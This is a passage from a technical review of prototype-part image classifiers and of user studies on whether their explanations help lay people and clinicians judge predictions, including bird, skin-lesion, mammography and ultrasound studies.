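| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 |

The task took six to ten minutes, and accuracy on CUB stayed at 84.3%. In a separate test with synthetic birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so users probably can't split prototypes indefinitely. The ratings after the split may be somewhat generous, because the participants had just spent several minutes labelling patches to improve these prototypes. The study also didn't compare the results with a random split.

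Purity for the ten selected bird prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Michalski and colleagues list the 0.90 beside the published averages of other models, but the comparison isn't fair because those averages cover all of a model's prototypes. Participants called more than nine in ten of the bird prototypes chosen by this rule inconsistent, yet such prototypes already had a purity of 0.84. Purity reflects only the most common part, so it can miss a second concept that appears in two of the ten patches, and it doesn't account for differences in colour.

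**Removing a prototype without retraining.** Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, make corrections almost immediate by computing many good models in advance. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet fixed and varies only the weights $w$ of the last layer. It also lets each prototype count only towards its own class. Near the best weights $w^*$, the training loss is approximately:

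$$\ell(w)\approx\ell(w^*)+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^{T}H\,(w-w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. All the weight vectors whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around $w^*$, called the Rashomon set. To remove a prototype, the method looks for points in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, it reports to the user that removing the prototype would push the loss above the limit.

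Suppose the cardinal class has two prototypes, a crest and a black face, both with a best weight of 1, and the loss may rise by at most 0.1:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.3\\0.3&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the crest's weight to zero and changing nothing else raises the loss by 0.2, which is too much. If the weight of the black face rises to 1.75 at the same time, the loss rises by only 0.0875. The crest can therefore be removed, because the black face's larger weight compensates for it. Similarly, in one of the researchers' bird networks, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

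Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones each. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes every time. Proto-RSet kept its accuracy while they removed up to 100 random prototypes, as did a simple method that deletes the prototypes and refits the remaining weights. Accuracy fell with ProtoPDebug and two other simple methods. The advantages of Proto-RSet over refitting are its speed and the warning it gives when a prototype is indispensable. The guarantee covers performance on the training images and relies on the approximation above.

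Keeping the backbone fixed is a problem when the user wants to remove a bias. The remaining prototypes may carry the same information as the removed one, as with the yellow squares on Gautam and colleagues' stop signs, and Proto-RSet may shift weight to them. Proto-RSet can guarantee that the model no longer uses a particular prototype, but not that it no longer uses the feature the user objected to. ProtoPDebug retrains the network, so it might change the features themselves.

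### Is agreement with people evidence of faithfulness?

Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, list correctness and coherence as separate properties of an explanation. Correctness is faithfulness to the model, and coherence is agreement with what people already know and believe. They need to be separate because a network may use evidence that no person would choose. For example, a faithful explanation of how BagNet recognises a tench has to show the anglers' fingers, and people who expected fins would call that a bad explanation.

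Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network only if an unfaithful explanation would have been less likely to agree. Most bird photographs barely meet this condition because the bird is in the middle, so a method that always highlighted the middle would often agree with people without using the network. Agreement is more informative when the images help distinguish between possible explanations, as when two similar species differ only in the crest and the method marks the crest but not the rest of the head. Even then, researchers have to check that changing the crest changes the prediction.

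User corrections need the same check. When YoursProtoP splits a head-and-wing prototype, it changes the network as well as the picture shown to the user, so the new wing prototype might well respond only to wings. The direct test would be to erase the wing from the image and see whether the wing prototype stops responding while the head prototype still responds. Michalski and colleagues used FunnyBirds, whose synthetic birds make this test easy, but they measured only how uniform the best patches were and how accurate the network remained.

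## HIVE: whether explanations help people judge a prediction

A person using a classifier has to decide whether to believe each prediction. An explanation may be faithful to the network and have easily recognised parts without helping with that decision. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree help people decide. It reports 19 studies with 50 people in each, 950 in all, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

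### Two tasks without class names

HIVE stands for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations. In its agreement task, a participant sees a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, and rates how confident they are that the prediction is right. In its distinction task, the participant sees explanations for four candidate classes side by side and picks the class they think is correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For a photograph of a cardinal, the options might be four Grad-CAM heatmaps, one each for the cardinal, the summer tanager and two other species.

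Participants never see the names of the candidate classes, because anyone who knows what a cardinal looks like could otherwise answer without the explanation. The drawback is that HIVE has no control group without explanations, since those participants would have had no basis for answering. It compares its results with chance instead.

Kim and colleagues simplified the longer explanations. For ProtoPNet, they showed only the matched patches, without similarity scores or weights, and asked people to rate how similar each pair looked. A ProtoTree with 511 nodes overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants in the distinction task saw the network's decisions up to the last two nodes and made those two themselves, which led them to one of four classes. Even so, a ProtoPNet study took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as one on Grad-CAM.

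### What people believed and what they picked

The table shows the results for bird species as percentages. The first two columns come from the agreement task and the last two from the distinction task.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right option picked, photograph classified correctly | Right option picked, photograph misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
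| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one has already been told. They may be right, but without a control group we can't tell whether the explanations caused this, since people might accept most predictions without them. With 50 participants per study, the figures for BagNet and ProtoPNet are also statistically compatible with random guessing.

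The gap between the first two columns is more informative, because someone who believed every prediction would have a gap of zero. The gap is 19.6 points for ProtoPNet and 18.0 for BagNet, so these explanations helped a little. It is only 5.2 for Grad-CAM and 3.2 for ProtoTree.

Grad-CAM nevertheless did best in the distinction task, probably because people could compare four heatmaps. A single heatmap that covers the bird looks convincing whether the species is right or wrong, but the heatmap for an unlikely species may look scattered or lie on the background in comparison.

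The 71.2% accuracy on correctly classified photographs may largely reflect people's ability to tell from the heatmaps which class the network predicted, since on those photographs the predicted class is also the correct one. Kim and colleagues tested this ability separately by asking people to identify the predicted class. When the network had misclassified a photograph, Grad-CAM users identified the predicted class 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They could often tell what the network had predicted, but not whether the prediction was justified. A faithful explanation of a mistake ought to point to the wrong class, so people also have to notice that the evidence is poor to catch the mistake.

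When BagNet classified a photograph correctly, participants shown its heatmaps identified the class it had chosen only 50.4% of the time, even though BagNet by design chooses the class with the most positive heatmap. The heatmaps for the leading classes evidently look much alike. Subtracting one from another would have shown where the leading class scored higher, but participants saw only the separate heatmaps.

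The ranking of the methods is partly uncertain. Individual scores varied so much that the difference between ProtoPNet and BagNet in the distinction task could be due to chance. ProtoTree's 33.8% isn't directly comparable with the other scores, because its users judged whether two prototypes were present instead of comparing four complete explanations. These users did understand the format, as they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly.

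On ImageNet, people picked the right option for correctly classified photographs 51.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 38.4% with BagNet. Telling them the photograph's true label lowered these figures slightly, to 49.2% and 34.8%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label led people to choose whichever heatmap covered the named object best, though that heatmap isn't necessarily the one for the correct class.

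### Similarity, localisation and the price of an explanation

Participants' similarity ratings barely followed ProtoTree's scores, with a correlation of 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues were looking for a negative correlation, presumably because they compared the ratings with the prototypes' ranks, where rank 1 is the best match. The rank correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12), and neither was statistically significant. These p-values are consistent with only ten data points, perhaps one for each rank. If so, −0.52 suggests moderate agreement that the test was too small to confirm. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

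Kim and colleagues also scored the Grad-CAM heatmaps with three automatic measures of how well they covered the object. These scores had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task. This is expected because a heatmap can cover the bird perfectly for both a right and a wrong species.

Finally, participants stated how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses such as automatic checkouts, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. ProtoPNet's largest loss of accuracy on birds was 3.5 points, so by this standard people would accept the loss. But the questions were hypothetical, and the participants had just used explanations that helped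 them only modestly. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 when they learned how well they had done.

### Objections to the design

Davoodi and colleagues designed their own study partly in response to HIVE. Their objection to rating scales applies to HIVE's agreement task and similarity ratings, but not to its distinction task, where people choose an option. They also consider the rectangles in ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's explanations misleading. HIVE tested the explanations as their inventors drew them, and more accurate drawings might have done better.

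Their other main objection is that HIVE hides the activation values and groups the prototypes by class, whereas ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities. A participant who sees two plausible matches can't tell if one counted ten times as much as the other. This is a real omission, but showing the values also has a drawback, because people in Davoodi and colleagues' test could guess ProtoPNet's decision from the numbers alone.

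In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise HIVE for simplifying some explanations more than others. They argue that complexity is a property of a method and should count against it. By that reasoning, HIVE's scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are too high, since a real user would face more prototypes and more decisions.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that their tasks are far from real use. They would have preferred to test bird experts who had to choose between methods for their own work.

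### Later studies with HIVE's tasks

Later researchers have mostly used HIVE's tasks to test new methods, without repeating the original comparison. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) presents ProtoConcepts, a method related to ProtoPNet that illustrates each prototype with several training patches instead of one. With about 50 people per method, ProtoConcepts users did significantly better than ProtoPNet users (p = 0.003). This supports the idea that people need several examples to see what a prototype represents.

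*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) tested its post-hoc prototype method with 60 people per dataset. On birds, participants believed 61.1% of the correct predictions and 70.6% of the wrong ones, so the explanations did not help them detect errors. With InfoDisent, a related method, the figures were 80.7% and 57.3%.

In a second task, people chose between explanations for the network's two leading classes. On birds, EPIC users picked the network's chosen class 55.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for InfoDisent users. The paper also lists 62.1% for ProtoConcepts and 51.5% for ProtoPNet, from the earlier study. Guessing would give 50%, so ProtoPNet users did little better than chance, although they had clearly beaten chance when choosing among HIVE's four options. The two leading classes are usually the hardest to tell apart, which may explain the difference between ProtoPNet's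 two results, but the networks and participants also differed.

Pach and colleagues' two-option test used only photographs that both LucidPPN and PIP-Net had classified correctly. Participants' 67.9% success rate with LucidPPN therefore shows how well they could identify the predicted class, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong prediction.

Users may also miss errors because an explanation points to the wrong evidence, for example by highlighting a bird's wing when the prediction depended on something else. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) painted over parts of images with a uniform colour and found that existing part-based vision transformers still assigned those parts 75% to 95% of their original evidence.

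### Learning to predict the network

Colin and colleagues instead tested whether people who had studied some explanations could predict what the network would do with a new image. They tested six heatmap methods in three settings on 1,150 people, with about 30 people for each method in each setting. Each participant studied five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. Participants saw no explanations during the test, so they could not read the answers from them.

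The first network distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. After five images, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the network's outputs, compared with 55.7% for people without explanations. In the other two settings, heatmaps helped slightly with leaves and not at all with kit foxes and red foxes. Fel and colleagues later compared CRAFT with these scores.

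Another group saw heatmaps that marked conspicuous regions of the image without using the network. This group did slightly worse on the huskies and foxes than people who saw no explanations, so the benefit in the husky test came from information about the network and not just from paying closer attention.

Colin and colleagues investigated why heatmaps failed on foxes. The deletion metric didn't explain the failure, since methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. The best predictor of usefulness was how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap shows which region mattered, which is enough if the network relies on snow, but if it relies on a fox's ears, a viewer also needs to know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. This explanation is plausible, but with only three pairs of classes the study can't rule out other explanations.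 For example, the network often confused the two fox classes, so its decisions on them may have followed no simple rule.

Faithfulness may still matter to users even though deletion scores weren't linked to usefulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that such studies compare methods that also differ in appearance and complexity, often with only small differences in the automatic scores. They therefore varied correctness directly. Two hundred people learned to predict the outputs of a simulated classifier on artificial time series, with highlighted regions that overlapped the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The study used time series so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about familiar objects.

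Accuracy was lower at 70% than at 100% but fell no further at 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Large errors in an explanation therefore hurt users' predictions, but small improvements in a faithfulness score may not help. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some people who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that someone has understood the rule. People may find real photographs easier or harder than these artificial signals, so the same threshold may not apply to images.

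### Heatmaps, similar images and matched patches

In other studies, people see the predicted class and accept or reject it, which is closer to how someone would use a bird app. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) did this with 320 lay people in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Everyone saw the predicted label, the network's confidence and a few example images of the class. Some groups also saw a heatmap, and one saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table shows how often people made the right decision.

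| Additional information | ImageNet (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation (optimised mask) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most conspicuous object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three most similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM did no better than a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier. This is consistent with HIVE's agreement task, where people who saw a single Grad-CAM heatmap believed right and wrong predictions almost equally often. Similar images helped on ImageNet, where people could see that a bird in the photograph lacked the colours of the birds shown beside it. People did worse with similar images on dog breeds, which look so alike that the images made wrong predictions more convincing. Eleven machine-learning researchers repeated the ImageNet task and also did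 better with similar images than with Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%), though each group had only five or six people.

Similar images don't show which part of the photograph matters. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) added boxes around matching patches. Its classifiers find the 50 training images most similar to the photograph, re-rank them by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and choose the most common class among the top 20. The user sees up to five of these images with the matched patches boxed. The study had 709 participants, about 60 per method on each dataset, and the classifier was right on half of the images shown.

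On birds, people made the right decision 69.7% of the time with the better of the two patch-matching classifiers, and 65.7% of the time when the same images appeared without the boxes. Only the boxes changed, so this comparison is some of the best evidence that pointing to parts helps people in a fine-grained task. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%. But they were judging a different network with different mistakes, so the explanations may not have caused the gap.

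The study also includes the control group that HIVE lacked. People who saw only a bird species and a confidence score accepted 58.8% of the network's mistakes, which is within HIVE's range of 53.6% to 67.2%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but much of what Kim and colleagues called confirmation bias may be a general tendency to accept predictions. Some explanations increase that tendency and others reduce it, since people accepted 66.8% of the mistakes when they saw similar images alone and 46.6% when they saw matched patches.

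### How the share of errors changes the ranking

Differences between the tasks explain several of the conflicts. Grad-CAM does well when people can compare heatmaps for several classes, or when the network relies on something in an unexpected place, such as snow. It does badly when people see only one heatmap and must judge whether a bird or dog belongs to one of two similar classes.

The share of wrong predictions in a study also affects its results, because some explanations make people more likely to accept any prediction. The model had mislabeled about two thirds of the images in the 2021 table, some because of adversarial perturbations. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered dog photographs to match the original dataset, where most predictions are right, showing people similar images went from one of the worst methods to the best, with 82.9% correct decisions.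 A rule that accepted every prediction above a fixed confidence was right 81.1% of the time.

The same reversal appears in the 2022 results for birds. The last column below is calculated from the first two, assuming people would behave the same way if the classifier were right 85% of the time, which is close to its real accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Right decisions, classifier right half the time | Right decisions, classifier right 85% of the time |
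|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 | 82.6 |
| Similar images | 96.3 | 33.2 | 64.8 | 86.8 |
| Matched patches | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 81.1 |

Users' decisions are five points more accurate with matched patches than with similar images when half of the predictions are wrong, and almost six points less accurate when 15% are wrong. Accuracy is equal when the classifier is right about 66% of the time. Someone who accepted every prediction would make the right decision 85% of the time in the last column, more often than the average user of matched patches.

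One way around this is to ask people only about uncertain cases. Nguyen and colleagues let the classifier decide alone when it was confident and gave the remaining images to people. Averaged over four classifiers, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 85.8% to 87.9%, but accuracy on birds stayed at 86.8%. Most participants knew too little about birds to correct the network where it was unsure.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) let people correct the concepts that a model had recognised. This brought their decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy, and it sometimes led them to trust the model too much.

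Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to missed errors and needless rejections. If missing an error is much worse than rechecking a correct prediction, matched patches may be the better choice even for an accurate classifier, because people who saw them caught over half of its mistakes instead of a third.

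## Medical images: part-based explanations and clinicians

Few participants in the bird studies could tell the species apart, but clinicians know which signs to look for in a medical image and have agreed names for many of them. They can therefore check a part-based explanation against medical knowledge. If they accepted wrong predictions as readily as HIVE's lay users did, the consequences would be much more serious.

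### IAIA-BL: from mass margins to malignancy

Radiologists describe breast masses with a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS, which includes terms for the mass's edge, or margin. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is fuzzy, and a spiculated one has fine lines radiating from it. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet to recognise these margin types in mammograms. It was accurate on validation images, but it relied on regions unrelated to the margin.

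The researchers started with 1,136 mammograms of masses from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. They left out masses with two types of margin, one because it was rare and the other because it helps little in judging malignancy. This left 516 images, 78 of them for testing. Most images had only a box around the mass, but on 30 images a radiologist marked the exact parts of the margin that mattered.

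IAIA-BL uses these marks in an extra loss. Each marked image $x_i$ has a mask $m_i$, which is 0 on the relevant pixels and 1 everywhere else. With $g_p$ for the similarity map of prototype $p$, $U$ for enlargement to the size of the image, and $P_{y_i}$ for the prototypes of the image's own margin type:

$$\text{Fine}=\sum_i\Big(\sum_{p\in P_{y_i}}\lVert m_i\odot U(g_p(x_i))\rVert_2+\sum_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\lVert g_p(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)$$

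Suppose a similarity map has four values, with 3 on a spicule and 2, 1 and 0 on healthy tissue. If the mass and the prototype are both spiculated, the mask removes the 3 and the penalty is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx2.2$. If the prototype is circumscribed instead and the map is the same, all four values count and the penalty is about 3.7. For images with only a box, the loss penalises matches outside the box.

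Because a margin can show the same sign in several places, IAIA-BL also averages the nine highest of the 196 similarities in each map, whereas ProtoPNet keeps only the highest. Barnett and colleagues removed some unhelpful prototypes, leaving 11.

The network predicts malignancy in a second step, using only its scores for the circumscribed ($c$), indistinct ($d$) and spiculated ($s$) types:

$$y=-16c-10d+6s,\qquad P(\text{malignant})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(y-155)/100\big)}$$

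With invented scores of $c=-6$, $d=-2$ and $s=20$, $y$ is 236 and the probability is 0.69. With $c=15$, $d=-4$ and $s=-5$, the probability is 0.02. Barnett and colleagues fitted this step after the margin classifier was finished, so the malignancy labels could not change how the classifier identified spiculated margins.

The table compares IAIA-BL with an ordinary ProtoPNet and with Grad-CAM on a VGG-16. AUROC is the chance that a random image of a given type scores higher for that type than a random image of another type. The last two rows show how much of the most strongly highlighted 5% of the image lay in the right place.

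| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Highlighted area within the lesion (%) | 94 | 51 | 45 |
| Highlighted area on the marked margin (%) | 41 | 24 | 21 |

IAIA-BL was about as accurate as the ordinary network, and its highlighting was much more likely to fall on the lesion. At the finer scale, more than half of the highlighted area still missed the marked margin, and the advantage over Grad-CAM is uncertain because Grad-CAM's 95% interval runs from 5% to 43%.

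The localisation scores are also partly circular, because IAIA-BL's loss trains it to highlight the marked regions. Both the loss and the scores use enlarged similarity maps, and in other prototype networks such maps often show the evidence in the wrong place. A better test of whether IAIA-BL ignores the surrounding tissue would have been to cover that tissue and check whether the similarity stayed the same.

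For malignancy, IAIA-BL's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists who had more information than the model. With only 75 test cases, these differences are uncertain. Barnett and colleagues argue that a probability alone has little use because doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 2%, so a change from 95% to 5% would not alter the recommendation. A radiologist might benefit more from seeing why the model called a margin spiculated, and could overrule it if the comparison looked wrong. Barnett and colleagues did not test this with radiologists.

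### PIP-Net: removing a shortcut from a skin cancer classifier

Outlining clinical signs takes up doctors' time. PIP-Net, which learns its parts before it sees class labels, takes less work to correct because a user can disable a prototype by setting its weights to zero. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) tried this on skin lesions and bone X-rays in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*.

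They chose the skin collection because it has a known flaw. About half of the photographs of benign lesions contain a coloured calibration patch, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. Using outlines of the patches from earlier work, they counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of its matches overlapped a patch, and 43 prototypes met this threshold.

To check that the network relied on coloured patches, the researchers pasted them into photographs of malignant lesions. They then set the weights of all patch-related prototypes to zero, without retraining, and repeated the test. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

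| Test photographs | Original network | Patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Malignant | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |

A coloured patch could make the network call most malignant lesions benign, which the overall accuracy of 94.1% did not show. Disabling the prototypes removed nearly all of this effect. The network then missed almost a third of malignant lesions, about as many as it had missed before on photographs without patches.

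This worked much better than the attempt to remove the yellow squares from a ProtoPNet for traffic signs, where the remaining prototypes still carried information about the square. PIP-Net may separate its parts more cleanly, but Nauta and colleagues also removed far more prototypes and had outlines to help find them. The shortcut may not be completely gone, because the repaired network still recognised 99.9% of benign lesions with patches, compared with 93.8% of those without. But the photographs with patches may just be easier, or may share other features that the network still uses.

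The second shortcut came from hospital data and was not known in advance. In a network for hip fractures, 20 of the 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to one X-ray view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. These patients are much more likely to have a broken hip. When Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes, the network gave scores of zero for about half of the images with that view and so abstained on them.

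Abstaining is safer than guessing from the type of view, but it leaves doctors without help for some of the patients most likely to need it. It is also less certain that these prototypes rely on a shortcut than it was for the coloured patches. A prototype that responds only to one view might detect the view itself, or it might detect how a fracture looks from that angle. Checking whether the prototypes responded equally to unbroken hips in the same view would help distinguish the two.

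Inspecting the prototypes revealed other problems in the data. One ankle prototype showed casts and splints, so the collection contained follow-up X-rays that should have been excluded. In a public collection of bone X-rays, a prototype for metal implants led to the discovery of an image wrongly labelled as normal. Most prototypes for "abnormal" in that collection showed metal plates, screws and artificial joints. These fit the label, but a doctor would be unlikely to overlook them.

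Some prototypes did correspond to clinical signs. From labels that said only whether an ankle was fractured, the network learned a prototype that consistently marked a common fracture of the fibula (Weber type B). Other prototypes marked soft tissue with no apparent medical relevance. According to Elhadri and colleagues, part-prototype models in medical applications tend to learn many irrelevant prototypes and few that are pure and unique. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that on chest X-rays, PIP-Net gave meaningful predictions for only two of 14 labels.

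### Sonographers estimating gestational age

To test whether prototypes help clinicians, researchers have to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did this with nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician. The participants estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and its explanation. The stages were at least a day apart.

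The model was a ProtoPNet that placed each fetus in one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Nicolson and colleagues removed its smaller weights so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the evidence on average, up from 42%. The clinicians saw regions of the new image beside similar regions of training images.

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
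| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range (%) | 35 | 70 | 73 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance (%) | – | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Weight of advice measures how far people move their estimates towards the model's. A clinician who first says 20 weeks, sees a prediction of 24 and changes the estimate to 23 has a weight of 0.75. Reliance counts as appropriate if the clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, or doesn't when it is further away.

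The prediction significantly reduced the clinicians' error, by almost eight days. The explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.6), and did not significantly change either measure of reliance. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. After the third stage, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance, the opposite of what the studies of lay users might suggest.

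Individual results varied widely around the average. Six clinicians became more accurate with the explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error), but a hospital couldn't use ratings given afterwards to decide in advance who should see the explanations.

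The participants' comments suggest one reason for the differences. One participant said the explanations had improved their trust and understanding, while another wrote that "the heat maps and boxes often bore no relationship to the test image". Average confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but trust in the model did not. By the end of the study, the participants were less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning for this task in their own practice.

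Ten people are too few to conclude that the explanations don't work. A paired calculation from the ten individual changes gives a 95% interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, not by judging its appearance, so they may have had no routine to compare with the prototypes, whereas a radiologist would have one for a spiculated margin.

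### Other reader studies

The model in *Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) rates eight attributes that radiologists already use to describe lung nodules, such as roundness and margin sharpness. For each attribute, it shows a training image with a similar value, called a prototype, and it predicts malignancy from the matched prototypes. Six radiologists judged nodules with the prediction alone, with the attribute scores, or with both scores and prototypes. The explanations helped them when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong. Similar images had much the same effect on lay people judging birds, so expertise and familiar attributes don't seem to stop explanations from misleading people.

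Mitra, Barnett and Rudin (2023), in *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, ran a preliminary study of IAIA-BL with one student, one physicist and one radiologist. The model's assistance made all three more confident when the model was right. The student's malignancy estimates improved, the physicist's got worse when the model was wrong, and the radiologist's didn't change. With only one person of each kind, these may just be individual differences.

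Readers also found it unhelpful when the two best comparison cases came from the same prototype, so Mitra and colleagues displayed the nearest other prototype instead. This change is questionable because, although it gives readers more variety, it may show a case that contributed less to the prediction.

Explanations can also lead experts to reject a correct prediction. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), a model that uses named concepts correctly called one lesion malignant, but seven of eight readers thought its heatmap marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. The readers checked the evidence before accepting the answer, as advocates of explanations want, but this led most of them to reject the right diagnosis. The paper presents this as one of several controversial cases, so it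 doesn't show how often this happens.

Many other studies ask clinicians to rate explanations without measuring their decisions, and the ratings don't agree well. In a study described in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025), a radiologist reviewed a ProtoPNet for breast masses and found the explanations satisfying for 89% of malignant predictions but only 50% of benign ones. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025), which used a three-dimensional form of mammography, two radiologists preferred the benign prototypes. Ratings from one or two people may reflect the rater or the dataset as much as the method.

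*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers all kinds of explanation and reports more favourable results. Of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change. But some of these gains combine the effects of predictions and explanations. In one study, accuracy on neurosurgical images rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps, but the predictions alone might have produced much of that gain, as they did for the sonographers.

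### Is finding a shortcut better evidence?

For a developer, the coloured-patch example is stronger evidence that the prototypes are useful than any gain in the reader studies. The prototypes suggested a specific fault, pasting in patches confirmed it, and disabling the prototypes largely repaired it. None of these steps depends on whether a clinician likes the explanation. An accuracy test on similar photographs would have missed the fault because the shortcut works on them too.

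Nauta and colleagues already knew about the patches, so the experiment shows that PIP-Net can display and remove a known shortcut, not that users would have discovered it. The hip X-rays are a better example of discovery, but they lack an equally clear test of the cause. A network can also rely on something that no image patch makes visible, such as the JPEG compression that ProtoPNet learned to use. There was also no comparison group of developers who used Grad-CAM or checked accuracy on photographs with and without patches, so it is unknown whether prototypes have an advantage over simpler methods.

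Using explanations to find a model's shortcuts before it reaches a hospital is also different from using them to help a doctor with one patient. To help the doctor, explanations must lead to better decisions than the prediction alone would, including when the model is wrong. The sonographer study made this comparison but was too small to settle the question, and the Proto-Caps study suggests that explanations can make the model's errors more persuasive. *GRAPE* (2026), which presents an interactive prototype model for medical images, likewise warns that a plausible explanation may be unfaithful and may anchor clinicians to the model's answer.

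Researchers rarely test for this. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 gave explicit explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. IAIA-BL's data came from a single health system, as did the hip and ankle X-rays, so it is also unclear whether the same prototypes or repairs would work on another hospital's equipment and patients.

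Nicolson and colleagues argue that regulators should evaluate how explanations affect different users as well as how accurate the model is. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, but four of the ten clinicians in the study did worse once they had explanations. The study recorded only first reactions. Over months of use, clinicians might learn which prototypes to trust or stop looking at them.
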